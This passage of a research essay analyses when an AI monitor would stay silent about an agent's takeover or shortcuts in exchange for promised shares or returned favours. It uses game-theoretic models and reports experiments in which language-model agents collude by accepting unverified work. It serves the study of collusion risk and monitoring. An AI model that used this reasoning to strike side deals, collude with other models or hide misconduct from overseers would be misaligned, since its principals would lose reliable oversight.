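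A monitor may not know whether the agent needs its cooperation to take over. It may therefore accept a small share when it could have used its veto to get a larger one, or hold out for a larger share when the agent can proceed without it.

### Offers the monitor has to guess

An agent can hardly make an offer in a transcript that its principal might read. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 avoids this problem by making its admission untraceable, perhaps through euphemisms in public documents that only Safer-4 would understand. In Carlsmith's example of the back door, the model that is supposed to provide the reward may not exist yet, so the earlier model has to work out for itself what it would receive.

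Without an explicit offer, a monitor has to guess how much the agent intends to give it, if anything. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent intends to give it a 10 percent share, and otherwise expects nothing. If *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, silence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as *h*. If the monitor thinks the share is any less likely, it reports.

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 settle their exact shares through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than haggling. Two systems that can't communicate might both do this calculation, but they would get the same answer only if they agreed about *p*, what humans would leave each of them, and who was stronger. An equal split is easier to guess. With *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, the monitor would accept an equal split only if it expected fewer than 20 parties to divide the world.

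The agent has to guess as well, because it may not know what the monitor wants. A promise of 10 percent would win over a monitor that values resources in proportion to their amount and has an *h* of 0.01, but not an easily satisfied monitor in the same position.

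## Whether the winner would keep its promise to the monitor

A promised share is worth something only if the agent would hand it over. The agent needs the monitor's silence before the takeover but needs nothing from it afterwards, and handing over the share would leave the agent with less for its own goals. Ordinary bribes have the same commitment problem, but someone cheated on a bribe can at least refuse to deal again.

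Let *r* be the chance that a winning agent keeps its promise. A monitor that values resources in proportion to their amount now stays silent when

*p* × *r* × *x* > *h*.

In the earlier example, the takeover has a one-in-five chance of success, the agent promises the monitor 10 percent, and humans would leave the monitor 1 percent. A monitor that was sure of the promise would value silence at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is more than the 0.01 it gets by reporting. If *r*, the chance that a winning agent keeps its promise, is 0.3, silence is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, so the monitor reports. It would need to put *r* above 0.5 to stay silent.

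The agent could promise a larger share, and 17 percent would be enough if *r* stayed at 0.3. But a larger promise is more tempting to break. If doubling the share to 20 percent halved *r* to 0.15, silence would still be worth only 0.006. Small promises are easier to believe, because a winner with even a slight preference for keeping its word might give up 1 percent of the world to do so. One percent could be enough for an easily satisfied monitor, provided humans would leave it nothing.

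The monitor also has to discount promises from humans. If humans have promised it 1 percent and it thinks they are 50 percent likely to deliver, reporting is worth 0.005, so silence, which is worth 0.006, is again the better choice.

### Why valuable promises are the hardest to believe

Economists call a version of this problem hold-up. Suppose a carmaker asks a supplier to build a mould that fits only one model of car door. The mould costs 100 to build, and the carmaker promises 130 for its use. Once built, the mould is worth only 20 as scrap, so the carmaker can cut its offer to 25 and the supplier will still accept. A supplier that foresees this won't build the mould, even though both firms would have gained. Firms avoid this with enforceable contracts, payment in advance, or a merger. The monitor's silence is like the mould, except that it has no scrap value once the takeover has succeeded.

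Political scientists study the same difficulty between states, which have no court above them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate. A monitor that the agent cheats after a takeover is in much the same position.

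Fearon also explains that a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it understands the rival's intentions perfectly. Reporting is the monitor's equivalent of that early attack, since it uses a power the monitor is about to lose. Even a monitor that doesn't think the agent is malicious has a motive to report if it sees that the agent will have no reason to pay.

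*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a party about to become stronger can credibly promise no more than the total to be divided minus what it could later secure by force, because it would never settle for less than it could take. Suppose the monitor could not win a fight against the victorious agent, but the fight would destroy 2 percent of the world's resources. The agent could then secure 98 percent by force, so it cannot credibly promise more than 2 percent. With *p* = 0.2, that promise is worth at most 0.004 to the monitor, less than the 0.01 it gets by reporting.

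In Powell's model, the rising party can also hand over what it has now, which it can't withhold later. But an AI agent has little to give now, perhaps some computing time or help with the monitor's work.

### Reading the promise in the agent's weights

In Yudkowsky's story of the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker, the monitor finds the agent's commitment in its code and verifies it. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, traces this idea to a time when many people expected advanced AI to have a compact design that another AI could read. Developers have instead trained very large neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Leskelä compares interpreting them to understanding the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which researchers still largely don't understand although it has only 302 neurons. The comparison is imperfect, because a file of weights is complete, whereas a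 map of the worm's neurons doesn't show how strongly each one affects the next. But having all the weights doesn't necessarily let a monitor read the commitment in them.

A monitor with access to the agent's weights could instead run a copy of the agent in a mock takeover and see whether it keeps its promise. An agent that recognised the test would keep its promise there but break it after a real takeover. Developers face the same difficulty when they test a model for hidden goals. A method that could prove the agent would keep its promise would probably also reveal that it was planning a takeover, so the method would help the agent only if the monitor had it and the developer didn't.

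Most monitors see only a transcript, so they can check what the agent has written and done but not its weights, even though the weights exist before the takeover. Even a full inspection covers only the system that exists now. Leskelä points out that an AI could secretly change its surroundings before opening itself to inspection. It might, for example, leave a backup elsewhere that has made no promises. Monitors also can't inspect a model that doesn't exist yet, like the one in Carlsmith's back-door example.

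Leskelä thinks AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read, because trust would let them make profitable deals. If so, early systems would be poor at making commitments even if they were superhuman in other ways. That is a problem for the agent, which needs the monitor to believe its promise while both are still hard to read.

The monitor and the agent could also turn to an arbitrator, a much more capable system that examines both and vouches for their intentions. Leskelä suggests that AI systems could build one together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. The arbitrator would have to be running before the monitor decided, and would need a lot of computing power that the developer didn't control.

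A less demanding possibility is a chain of trust. In Leskelä's example, A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they share a history, so A and C can deal through B. If the monitor thought each link was 80 percent reliable, it might put *r* at 0.64, which is enough in the running example. But the intermediary model would learn about the plot and could report it. That model would also be judging the agent by its behaviour before the takeover, when the agent still had reasons to cooperate.

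### Building a successor with both goals

The agent wouldn't need to keep a promise if the system that won the takeover wanted what the monitor wants. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AI systems to two companies that can either trade or merge. To merge, the AIs would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each values every possible outcome), then transfer everything they own to it. Each would have to check the new AI only while it was being built, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what an existing AI is running.

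*Value handshakes* proposes setting the weights in proportion to each side's strength, such as its chance of winning a war. Under this rule, the monitor would have to merge before the takeover, because its strength is its ability to report. Its weight would fall to almost nothing once a report could no longer stop the agent.

The case for a weighted average comes from the economist John Harsanyi. A plan is efficient if no other plan would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Harsanyi's theorem implies that when the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when their beliefs differ.

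In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. But a robot that gives Alice's and Bob's values fixed, equal weights would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, and no other fixed weights would give both of them 27.

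Critch and Russell prove that an efficient robot has to shift its priorities towards whoever better predicted what it observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees a red cake, which Alice predicted better. The weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for an equal split, so the robot gives her all of it.

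A monitor and an agent might disagree about how humans would respond to a takeover. Both could prefer a successor that settled the disagreement like a bet, but the loser might end up with almost nothing. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled. A merged system avoids this problem if neither party keeps any power to withdraw. Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes that both parties know the plan and each other's beliefs, which a monitor reading a transcript would not know. Critch (2017) warns in an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, that parties who find the bargaining too complicated are more likely to fall back on not cooperating, which for the monitor means filing its report.

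Averaging two AIs' goals doesn't always produce a merger that both would accept. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a paperclip-maker and a staple-maker that each want at least 60 percent of the universe and get no value from less. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. They could toss a coin first and give the new AI the winner's goal, but both would have to trust that the toss was fair.

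Verifying the successor may also be harder than Dai expected in 2008. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* criticises the scenario in which Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 design a joint successor, arguing that if Agent-5 is far more capable, the weaker model can't tell whether Agent-5 is building what they agreed. Gatlen adds that a model's values are bound up with the rest of its network, and gives a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately, though this figure is explicitly a guess based on intuition. In the AI Futures Project follow-up, three AI systems design Consensus-1 to enforce their division of space, but they aren't entirely confident that it will.

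Gatlen considers a simpler contract in which the two systems hold a lottery to decide which of them survives. Suppose open conflict had a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent in control. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80 percent chance and DeepCent a 20 percent chance would double both sides' chances. But the loser would have to let the winner delete it, so this contract also has the commitment problem.

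Most monitors have to decide when no joint successor exists. The exception is a monitor that reviews an agent's work on training the next model. It could check whether the training code and data favour its own goal as well as the agent's, but it would still have to predict what goals the training would produce, which developers can't do reliably. The developer can also make merging harder. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets humans shut down or change it and its successors seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't.

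### Power that outlasts the takeover

A monitor could demand what it was promised only if it still had some power after the takeover, such as control of essential computers or a hidden way to disable the winner. Evidence it had saved wouldn't help, because nobody could act on it.

Suppose the monitor has a 5 percent chance of winning a fight with the agent after the takeover, and the fight would destroy 2 percent of everything. The agent could expect 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1 percent from fighting, so it can credibly promise the monitor up to 6.9 percent. The monitor could expect 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9 percent, so it would accept anything above that. With *p* = 0.2, silence is worth between 0.0098 and 0.0138 to the monitor. Whether that beats an *h* of 0.01 depends on who has the better bargaining position. In Fearon's model, the stronger side offers just enough to prevent a fight.

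Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Similarly, an agent could give the monitor control of a computing cluster in advance. The monitor could test that control before deciding by running something on the cluster, but it couldn't check whether the agent would be able to cut off the power later. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Deep-1 and Agent-4 go further and combine hundreds of thousands of their instances into one interdependent system that runs throughout the company, so that neither can betray the other. A monitor that shuts down after its verdict couldn't keep a cluster or take part in such a system.

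The agent might also compensate the monitor in instalments while the monitor could still report it. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but may fight if a single concession, such as a strategic mountain pass, shifts it suddenly. A takeover has a similar step, after which humans can no longer stop it. The monitor would need to receive its full compensation before that step, but the agent can't hand over a share of the world until it has won.

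### A reputation to protect

A winner might keep its promise to one monitor so that other AI systems would continue to trust it. Suppose breaking the promise would save the winner 10 percent of the world, and it values the other systems' future cooperation at 30 percent of the world. If there is a one-in-five chance that they would find out and stop cooperating, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 6 percent, which is less than the 10 percent saved, so the winner breaks it. If the chance is two in five, the expected loss is 12 percent, so the winner keeps the promise.

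Reputation gives the winning agent a reason to keep its promise only if other powerful systems survive the takeover, because an agent that controls everything no longer needs to be trusted. If several systems share power, the others would have to know what the agent promised, which it had good reason to keep secret. They might also prefer to divide the monitor's share among themselves.

*Trustworthy Computing* proposes a computing environment in which AI systems trust each other enough to act together against any that break agreements. If such an environment existed before the takeover, the monitor could check whether it worked and whether the agent belonged to it. But it would hold the agent to its promise only if the agent couldn't leave or overpower the other members after winning, and if those members were willing to enforce an agreement made against humans.

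The evidence available to the monitor now is the agent's record with other models. If the agent has returned small favours, that shows how it behaves when it expects to need the other model again. It shows much less about what the agent would do if it controlled a tenth of the world and no longer needed anyone.

### A disposition to keep promises

The agent might keep its promise simply because it is disposed to keep promises. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example of why this disposition is useful. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver nearby will take him home if he pays on arrival. The man has no money with him, never does what will be worse for himself, and can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves him in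 the desert.

Suppose the fare is $100 and the detour costs the driver $40. The driver will take the man if he is more than 40 percent likely to pay. If the rescue is worth $10,000 to the man, he ends up $9,900 better off by being someone who would pay, because otherwise he would be left stranded.

Drivers usually can't read a stranger's character perfectly, but in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that they need only read it fairly well. Suppose drivers pick up 70 percent of hitchhikers who would pay and 40 percent of those who wouldn't. Hitchhikers who would pay can then expect 0.7 × $9,900 = $6,930, and those who wouldn't can expect 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a person who keeps agreements with others who will keep theirs. He also held that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on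 it, even when the time comes to pay.

The standard reply accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second. A disposition can be worth having even if it sometimes makes a person act irrationally. Parfit's example is a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under it is not. Critics also point out that it would be better still to look trustworthy without being so. If drivers couldn't tell which hitchhikers would pay and picked up half of each kind, those who wouldn't pay would expect $5,000 and those who would pay would expect $4,950.

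An agent that promises the monitor 10 percent of its winnings in return for silence faces a similar choice between keeping and breaking its promise. If an agent that would break the promise can secure silence half the time, one that would keep it needs to secure silence about 56 percent of the time to do equally well, because it gives up a tenth of what it wins. The monitor would have to tell the two agents apart well enough to produce at least that difference.

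An agent with a firm enough disposition to keep its promise will do so whether or not it is rational, so the monitor doesn't have to settle the argument about rationality. But an agent that can rewrite itself might agree with Gauthier's critics after it wins, and remove the disposition. Even if the agent has the disposition before the takeover, the monitor can't observe whether it will last afterward.

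The agent is also deceiving the principal it is supposed to serve, so the monitor already knows that it doesn't honour all its obligations. The agent might regard only promises to other AI systems as binding, much as some criminals cheat strangers but not their partners. The monitor could look for cases in which the agent kept a promise to a model that could no longer help or harm it, even though breaking the promise would have benefited the agent. Without such evidence, the monitor has little reason to put *r* above 0.5.

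## Favours returned across episodes

A monitor has little reason to believe an agent's promise to reward it after taking over the world, because the agent would no longer need it by then. But two models doing ordinary work may soon need each other again. One may write code this week while the other reviews it, and next week they may swap. If each lets the other's shortcuts pass, both can gain without any payment, and the prospect of future favours gives each a reason to keep doing so.

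### How much future a favour needs

Game theorists study such arrangements as repeated games, in which players face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened before. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show how cooperation based on reciprocity can start among selfish players and then survive competition with them. One successful strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move.

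Suppose two models meet once per period, and a coin toss decides which is the agent and which is the monitor. The agent always cuts a corner. If the monitor stays silent, the agent gains *b* points and the monitor loses *c*. (An earlier formula used *b* for the monitor's concern for the principal, but here it is only the agent's gain.) On average, each model receives the favour in half the periods and grants it in the other half, so the arrangement is worth (*b* − *c*)/2 points per period to each.

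Let *D* be how much a period counts compared with the one before it. A *D* of 0.9 could mean that a model is slightly impatient, or that there is a one-in-ten chance after each meeting that the two never meet again. All the future periods together then count *D* + *D*<sup>2</sup> + *D*<sup>3</sup> + …, or *D*/(1 − *D*) times as much as the present one. If a single report ends the arrangement for good, a monitor that reports saves *c* now and gives up everything later. It stays silent when

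*c* ≤ *D*/(1 − *D*) × (*b* − *c*)/2.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, the arrangement is worth 4 points per period, so *D* must be at least 1/3. If *D* is the chance of meeting again, a value of 1/3 means an average of only half a further meeting. With *c* = 5, as in the earlier examples, *D* must be at least 2/3.

These figures apply only if the agent always finds out who reported it. Often it won't, because its episode may end before the verdict, or the principal may act on the report weeks later. If the agent finds out only 5 percent of the time, the monitor risks only 5 percent of the future gains by reporting. With *c* back at 2, *D* must then be at least 0.91, which means an average of ten further meetings instead of half a meeting.

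Trading favours also works only if the two models can't predict which meeting will be their last. If both can predict that they will meet exactly ten times, the monitor has nothing to gain by staying silent in the tenth. Silence in the ninth then can't bring a favour in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

The exchange also depends on how often the coin toss makes a model the agent. If a model is the agent only one time in five, it expects 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points per period, so *D* must be at least 0.83. If it is the agent less than one time in six, it loses more by granting favours than it gains by receiving them. Many developers use dedicated monitors that never act as agents, and the exchange would not be worthwhile for those monitors however patient they were. The agent would have to return the favour in another form, such as by pointing out the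 trivial faults that raise a monitor's score.

### Bargains that hold without a court

*Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (Tirole, 1992) distinguishes models in which something like a court enforces the side-contract from models in which the side-contract must be self-enforcing.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort 1999) takes the second approach. In its model, an interest group captures a regulatory agency through repeated dealings, and its success depends on each side's patience and information. This helps explain the losses on transfers that the standard models assume, such as the missing fifth of every bribe in the contractor example. A promise is credible only if the party making it would rather keep it than lose the relationship. Some bargains that a court could enforce therefore fail, much as they would if part of every bribe were lost.

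*A Theory of Bureaucratization Based on Reciprocity and Collusive Behavior* (Martimort, 1997) describes an organisation whose members exchange favours and pursue their own aims at the firm's expense. This collusion becomes harder to prevent over time, so the firm makes its incentives less flexible and in the long run turns into a bureaucracy. If AI systems behaved similarly, testing a newly paired monitor and agent would understate the risk of collusion after they had worked together for a year. Rotating the monitors would be an obvious response.

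A favour that others can see may also work better than a secret payment. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) show that a firm may prefer to offer regulators lucrative jobs later instead of bribes, because hiring a former regulator shows publicly that the firm rewards leniency. An AI agent could build a similar record if monitors could read the reviews it had written and see that it had been generous to models that passed its work, but the principal could read those reviews too.

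### Who collects the repayment

The people and firms in these theories last long enough to have their favours returned. A monitor's episode may end before a favour is returned, so the returned favour has to benefit something that outlasts the episode.

A favour to a later instance with the same weights is worth nothing to a monitor whose only goal is its own score. It would be worth something to a monitor whose goal is to keep its weights in use, if passing the later instance's work made the developer less likely to replace the model.

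Repayment works best when it advances an impersonal goal. Suppose model A wants a river left undammed and model B wants a forest left unlogged, and neither cares about the other's goal. An instance of A reviews B's slanted forestry report and lets it pass. A month later, an instance of B passes A's slanted report on the dam. Both original instances have shut down by then, but each has got what it wanted.

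The later instance of B can return A's favour only if it knows about it. It could learn this from a shared memory file, a code repository or a log of past reviews. A monitor that starts every episode with a blank memory and sees only one transcript has no such record. If no later instance can tell whether A stayed silent or reported, A's betrayals always go unnoticed, and no value of *D* is high enough.

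The instance of B also has to recognise that it is dealing with A, though not which instance of A, because they all have the same goals. A developer may hide which model wrote the work, but the agent's style might still reveal it. An agent might also claim to be A when it isn't.

### What models do with a record

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory affects cooperation between copies of the same model. Two or three copies played up to 500 rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with a 99 percent chance of another round after each one. The experimenters varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80. All seven models tested were open models well behind today's best.

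Without any memory, most models protected themselves instead of cooperating, and in two of the games they almost never cooperated. Seeing just the last two rounds raised cooperation sharply, as the theory predicts, but a longer record often lowered it. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 percent of cases in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two rounds, but in only 20.6 percent when it saw 80. Cooperation fell with a longer record in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues think that one accidental betrayal provokes retaliation, which stays in the record and provokes more. When they replaced the record with an invented one full of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered.

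A monitor and an agent with a long shared log might have the same trouble, because an honest mistake by the monitor would look like a betrayal and stay in the log for months. But in the other 10 combinations, the models cooperated at least 95 percent of the time, however long the record was. Models that cooperate whatever the record contains may not be returning favours.

Changing partners reduces cooperation more. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2, played four such games, scored from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.07 when they played only once, 0.59 when they kept the same partner, and 0.32 when they got a new partner each round and could see how it had treated others. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners lowered the score to 0.23.

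When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected. They sometimes mentioned reciprocity in their reasoning when they had a fixed partner, but not when partners changed. In a large company with thousands of instances, the same two rarely meet twice, so a monitor shouldn't expect much from other models in return for its silence.

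The chance of further rounds didn't affect cooperation as the theory suggests either. With a fixed partner, models cooperated about as often in the prisoner's dilemma whether that chance was 70, 80 or 90 percent. That result alone is compatible with the theory, because any chance above 50 percent was enough to sustain cooperation with the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues used. But with changing partners, models cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what they would do if they were weighing future favours.

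Selection could make reciprocity more common. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most points. With fixed partners, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. A developer that keeps the highest-scoring agents could similarly end up with agents that are good at trading favours, if those trades raise their scores.

### Enforcement by a whole community

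Models that rarely meet the same partner twice could still deter each other from betrayal if it eventually hurt the betrayer. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though each member knows only what has happened to it. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) shows that this can work in a large population whose members can't recognise each other.

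The threat of contagion deters players from cheating first. Once a player is cheated, it starts cheating everyone it meets, they do the same, and cooperation collapses throughout the community. Ellison finds that the players don't have to be excessively patient and that the arrangement can survive a small amount of noise.

Contagion would spread more slowly among monitors and agents because only the agent can be betrayed. A reported agent retaliates only when it is next a monitor. So if 100 models pair up at random each period and a coin toss decides their roles, the number that report grows by about half each period and takes at least ten periods to reach 100.

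Suppose that the first betrayer reports every time, still receives favours for ten periods, and receives none after that. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, it saves 2 points immediately and gains an extra point in each of the next ten periods, but loses 4 points in every later one. Silence is still better if *D* is about 0.87 or more. This is well above 1/3, but a model that is likely to work in the same company for a long time could have a *D* that high.

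A monitor that reports every time would be harder for the community to tolerate than occasional noise, because it would keep setting off new retaliation. To prevent this, the others would have to identify that monitor and retaliate against it alone, which requires much more information than personal experience provides. Kandori's second result concerns communities whose members carry a label, such as a reputation, that changes with their behaviour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents: to help those known to have helped others, they must continually assess and share everyone's reputation. A reputation for hiding misconduct would be awkward to share where the principal can read it.

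Language models may also be poor at judging reputations. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current models tend to be too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run. That weakness would help the principal, because a monitor would have less reason to stay silent if other models forgave it for reporting.

### Short-lived members of a lasting group

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, shows that people with a limited time in an organisation will cooperate more if the organisation goes on indefinitely. Someone in their last year has no future benefit to work for, but younger members do. It can therefore be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks and let them benefit later.

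In the AI case, every instance might start as a monitor and later become an agent. A young monitor loses 2 points by staying silent about an older agent, and later gains 10 when a younger monitor stays silent about it. The exchange is worthwhile if *D*, here the weight of the later stage, is at least 0.2. The instance never has to grant a favour at the end of its life, when it would have no reason to. But each new monitor has to know whether its agent stayed silent when young, because otherwise an instance could report everyone and still receive the favour. The new monitor wasn't there to see this, and the agent could lie about it.

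Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves that groups with overlapping generations of members can sustain roughly any outcome that benefits everyone, if the members live and overlap for long enough. People may not find these outcomes, though. Participants in a simple version of the game failed to take advantage of its structure (*Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, 2001). AI instances would also have less control, because the developer decides which roles they get and in what order.

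### Training as a form of memory

If the developer is training a model, earlier episodes can affect its behaviour even when it has no written record of them. Each episode changes the weights slightly, so the model's behaviour in episode 1,000 reflects how its partner treated it in the first 999.

For the agent to return a favour this way, the monitor's silence would have to change the agent's weights so that the agent later does something that raises the monitor's score. Ordinary training reinforces what the monitor did in an episode according to the score from that episode, so it would discourage a silence that lowered the monitor's score by 2 points now and raised it by 10 points a thousand episodes later.

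Some training methods do account for longer-term effects. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA, a 2018 method in which each learner accounts for how its actions will affect its opponent's next update. A later method, M-FOS, lets a learner influence its opponent's learning without an explicit model of the opponent's behaviour. A monitor trained this way could learn to steer an agent's development to its own advantage.

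Similar behaviour can arise without special methods. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, a class that includes language models, against a variety of partners, with each model learning only from its own rewards. The models adapted to their partners within an episode, so a partner could extort concessions by changing how it treated them. When both sides could do this, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. A developer who trains a monitor with many different agents to make it more robust might inadvertently teach it to trade favours.

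Training can produce leniency even more directly if the principal rewards it by mistake. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers and mark them against a checklist, then trained it on its own marks. The marks went up, but accuracy on a separate test of following instructions fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent after 400 training steps. They call this "always-yes collapse", because the model ends up approving almost everything. To prevent it, they had to add correctly labelled examples and a penalty for approving too much.

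A separate verifier can also become lenient. *Sci-CoE* (2026) explains that if training rewards a verifier only when solutions pass its tests, the verifier can settle on trivial tests, such as whether the answer has the right format. Neither case involves returning a favour. The lenient verifier is rewarded immediately, so its leniency doesn't depend on valuing later rewards, remembering its partner or expecting to meet it again.

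### Two agents and a rule they couldn't follow

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what sustains leniency between models that check each other's work. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, both test a piece of code and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange short messages about their evidence and accept or reject each other's work. A correct verdict earns 10 points each for the agent that gave it and the agent whose work it judged.

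The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of every tool the partner used. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and each message can hold only 200. An agent can therefore follow the rules only by rejecting the work, even though the work is usually correct and accepting it would usually earn more.

New agents began by rejecting summaries. They earned nothing for rejecting correct work, and they learned from a review after each episode that their verdicts had been wrong. They then started to accept summaries. In some pairs, one agent proposed accepting each other's work if it seemed reasonable, and the other agreed. More often, an agent relaxed the rule privately. In pairs that never received rewards, the two agents never accepted each other's work in the same episode.

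Cahyono treated collusion as established once both agents had accepted in two episodes. He then saved the pair's history so that he could resume it several times, making a different change each time. He saved 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
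| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the reward hardly affected two of the models, even in pairs that had made an explicit agreement. A penalty had a clear effect only on GPT-6-Luna, and only when the agent received a message identifying the rule it had broken.

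Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Gemini pairs established collusion within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

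The collusion persisted through the agents' memories, but the models relied on different parts of them. Deleting the old messages ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45 percent in Gemini and made no difference to DeepSeek. Deleting the agents' private reflections had little effect on any of them. In a small follow-up, GPT-6-Luna could remember only its last five episodes. Its collusion declined as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, although the later episodes it still remembered included some collusion.

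The most reliable way to end the leniency was to make it possible for the agents to follow the rule they had been breaking. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length so that the complete logs could get through, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none of it.

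### Reciprocity or habit

An agent that accepts its partner's work in order to have its own accepted should stop when the partner leaves or starts rejecting, but the agents in Cahyono's experiment mostly kept accepting. In one test, he told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner, Bob, was new and remembered nothing of their earlier episodes. The agent accepted 73 percent of the time, the same rate as without the notice, and none of its 146 explanations mentioned the change. The partner still had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer that rejected their work than with their old partner. They may have been retaliating, but the newcomer also kept citing the rule, which could have reminded them of it.

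The agents also did more than repeat their past behaviour. When Cahyono took histories that consisted mostly of rejections and changed the rule to allow summaries, the agents accepted almost immediately. Cahyono concludes that a colluding agent has learned that a summary is good enough evidence, whoever its partner is. This behaviour can be called a habit only if "habit" includes a belief of this kind.

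The condition for returning a favour explains why reciprocity wasn't necessary. Accepting correct work immediately earned the agent 10 points, so its *c* was below zero while the reward lasted, and it would have accepted even if it had expected never to meet its partner again.

Two further tests, both run only with GPT-6-Luna, came closer to a request for a favour. In one, Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and reminded Alice that he had accepted her last one. Alice accepted his wrong work in 2 of 27 cases. The scoring rule weakens this evidence against reciprocity, because Bob earned nothing when Alice accepted a wrong answer. Alice would have lost points by doing as he asked, without helping him.

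In the other, more telling test, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and said that the partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully answered no. Lying would not have lowered the agent's own score, so even a slight chance that the partner would return the favour would have justified it. None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. The same agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, then told the auditor that it had never arrived. They were willing to break a rule that got in the way of an accurate verdict, but not to lie to protect each other.

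A monitor like this would be a problem for a principal who relied on the rule, but it probably wouldn't help an agent hide a back door. The findings come from one game, though, and not all of them carried over to another kind of task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of testing code, they kept colluding in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the reward had stopped.

### Prices, truces and simultaneous betrayal

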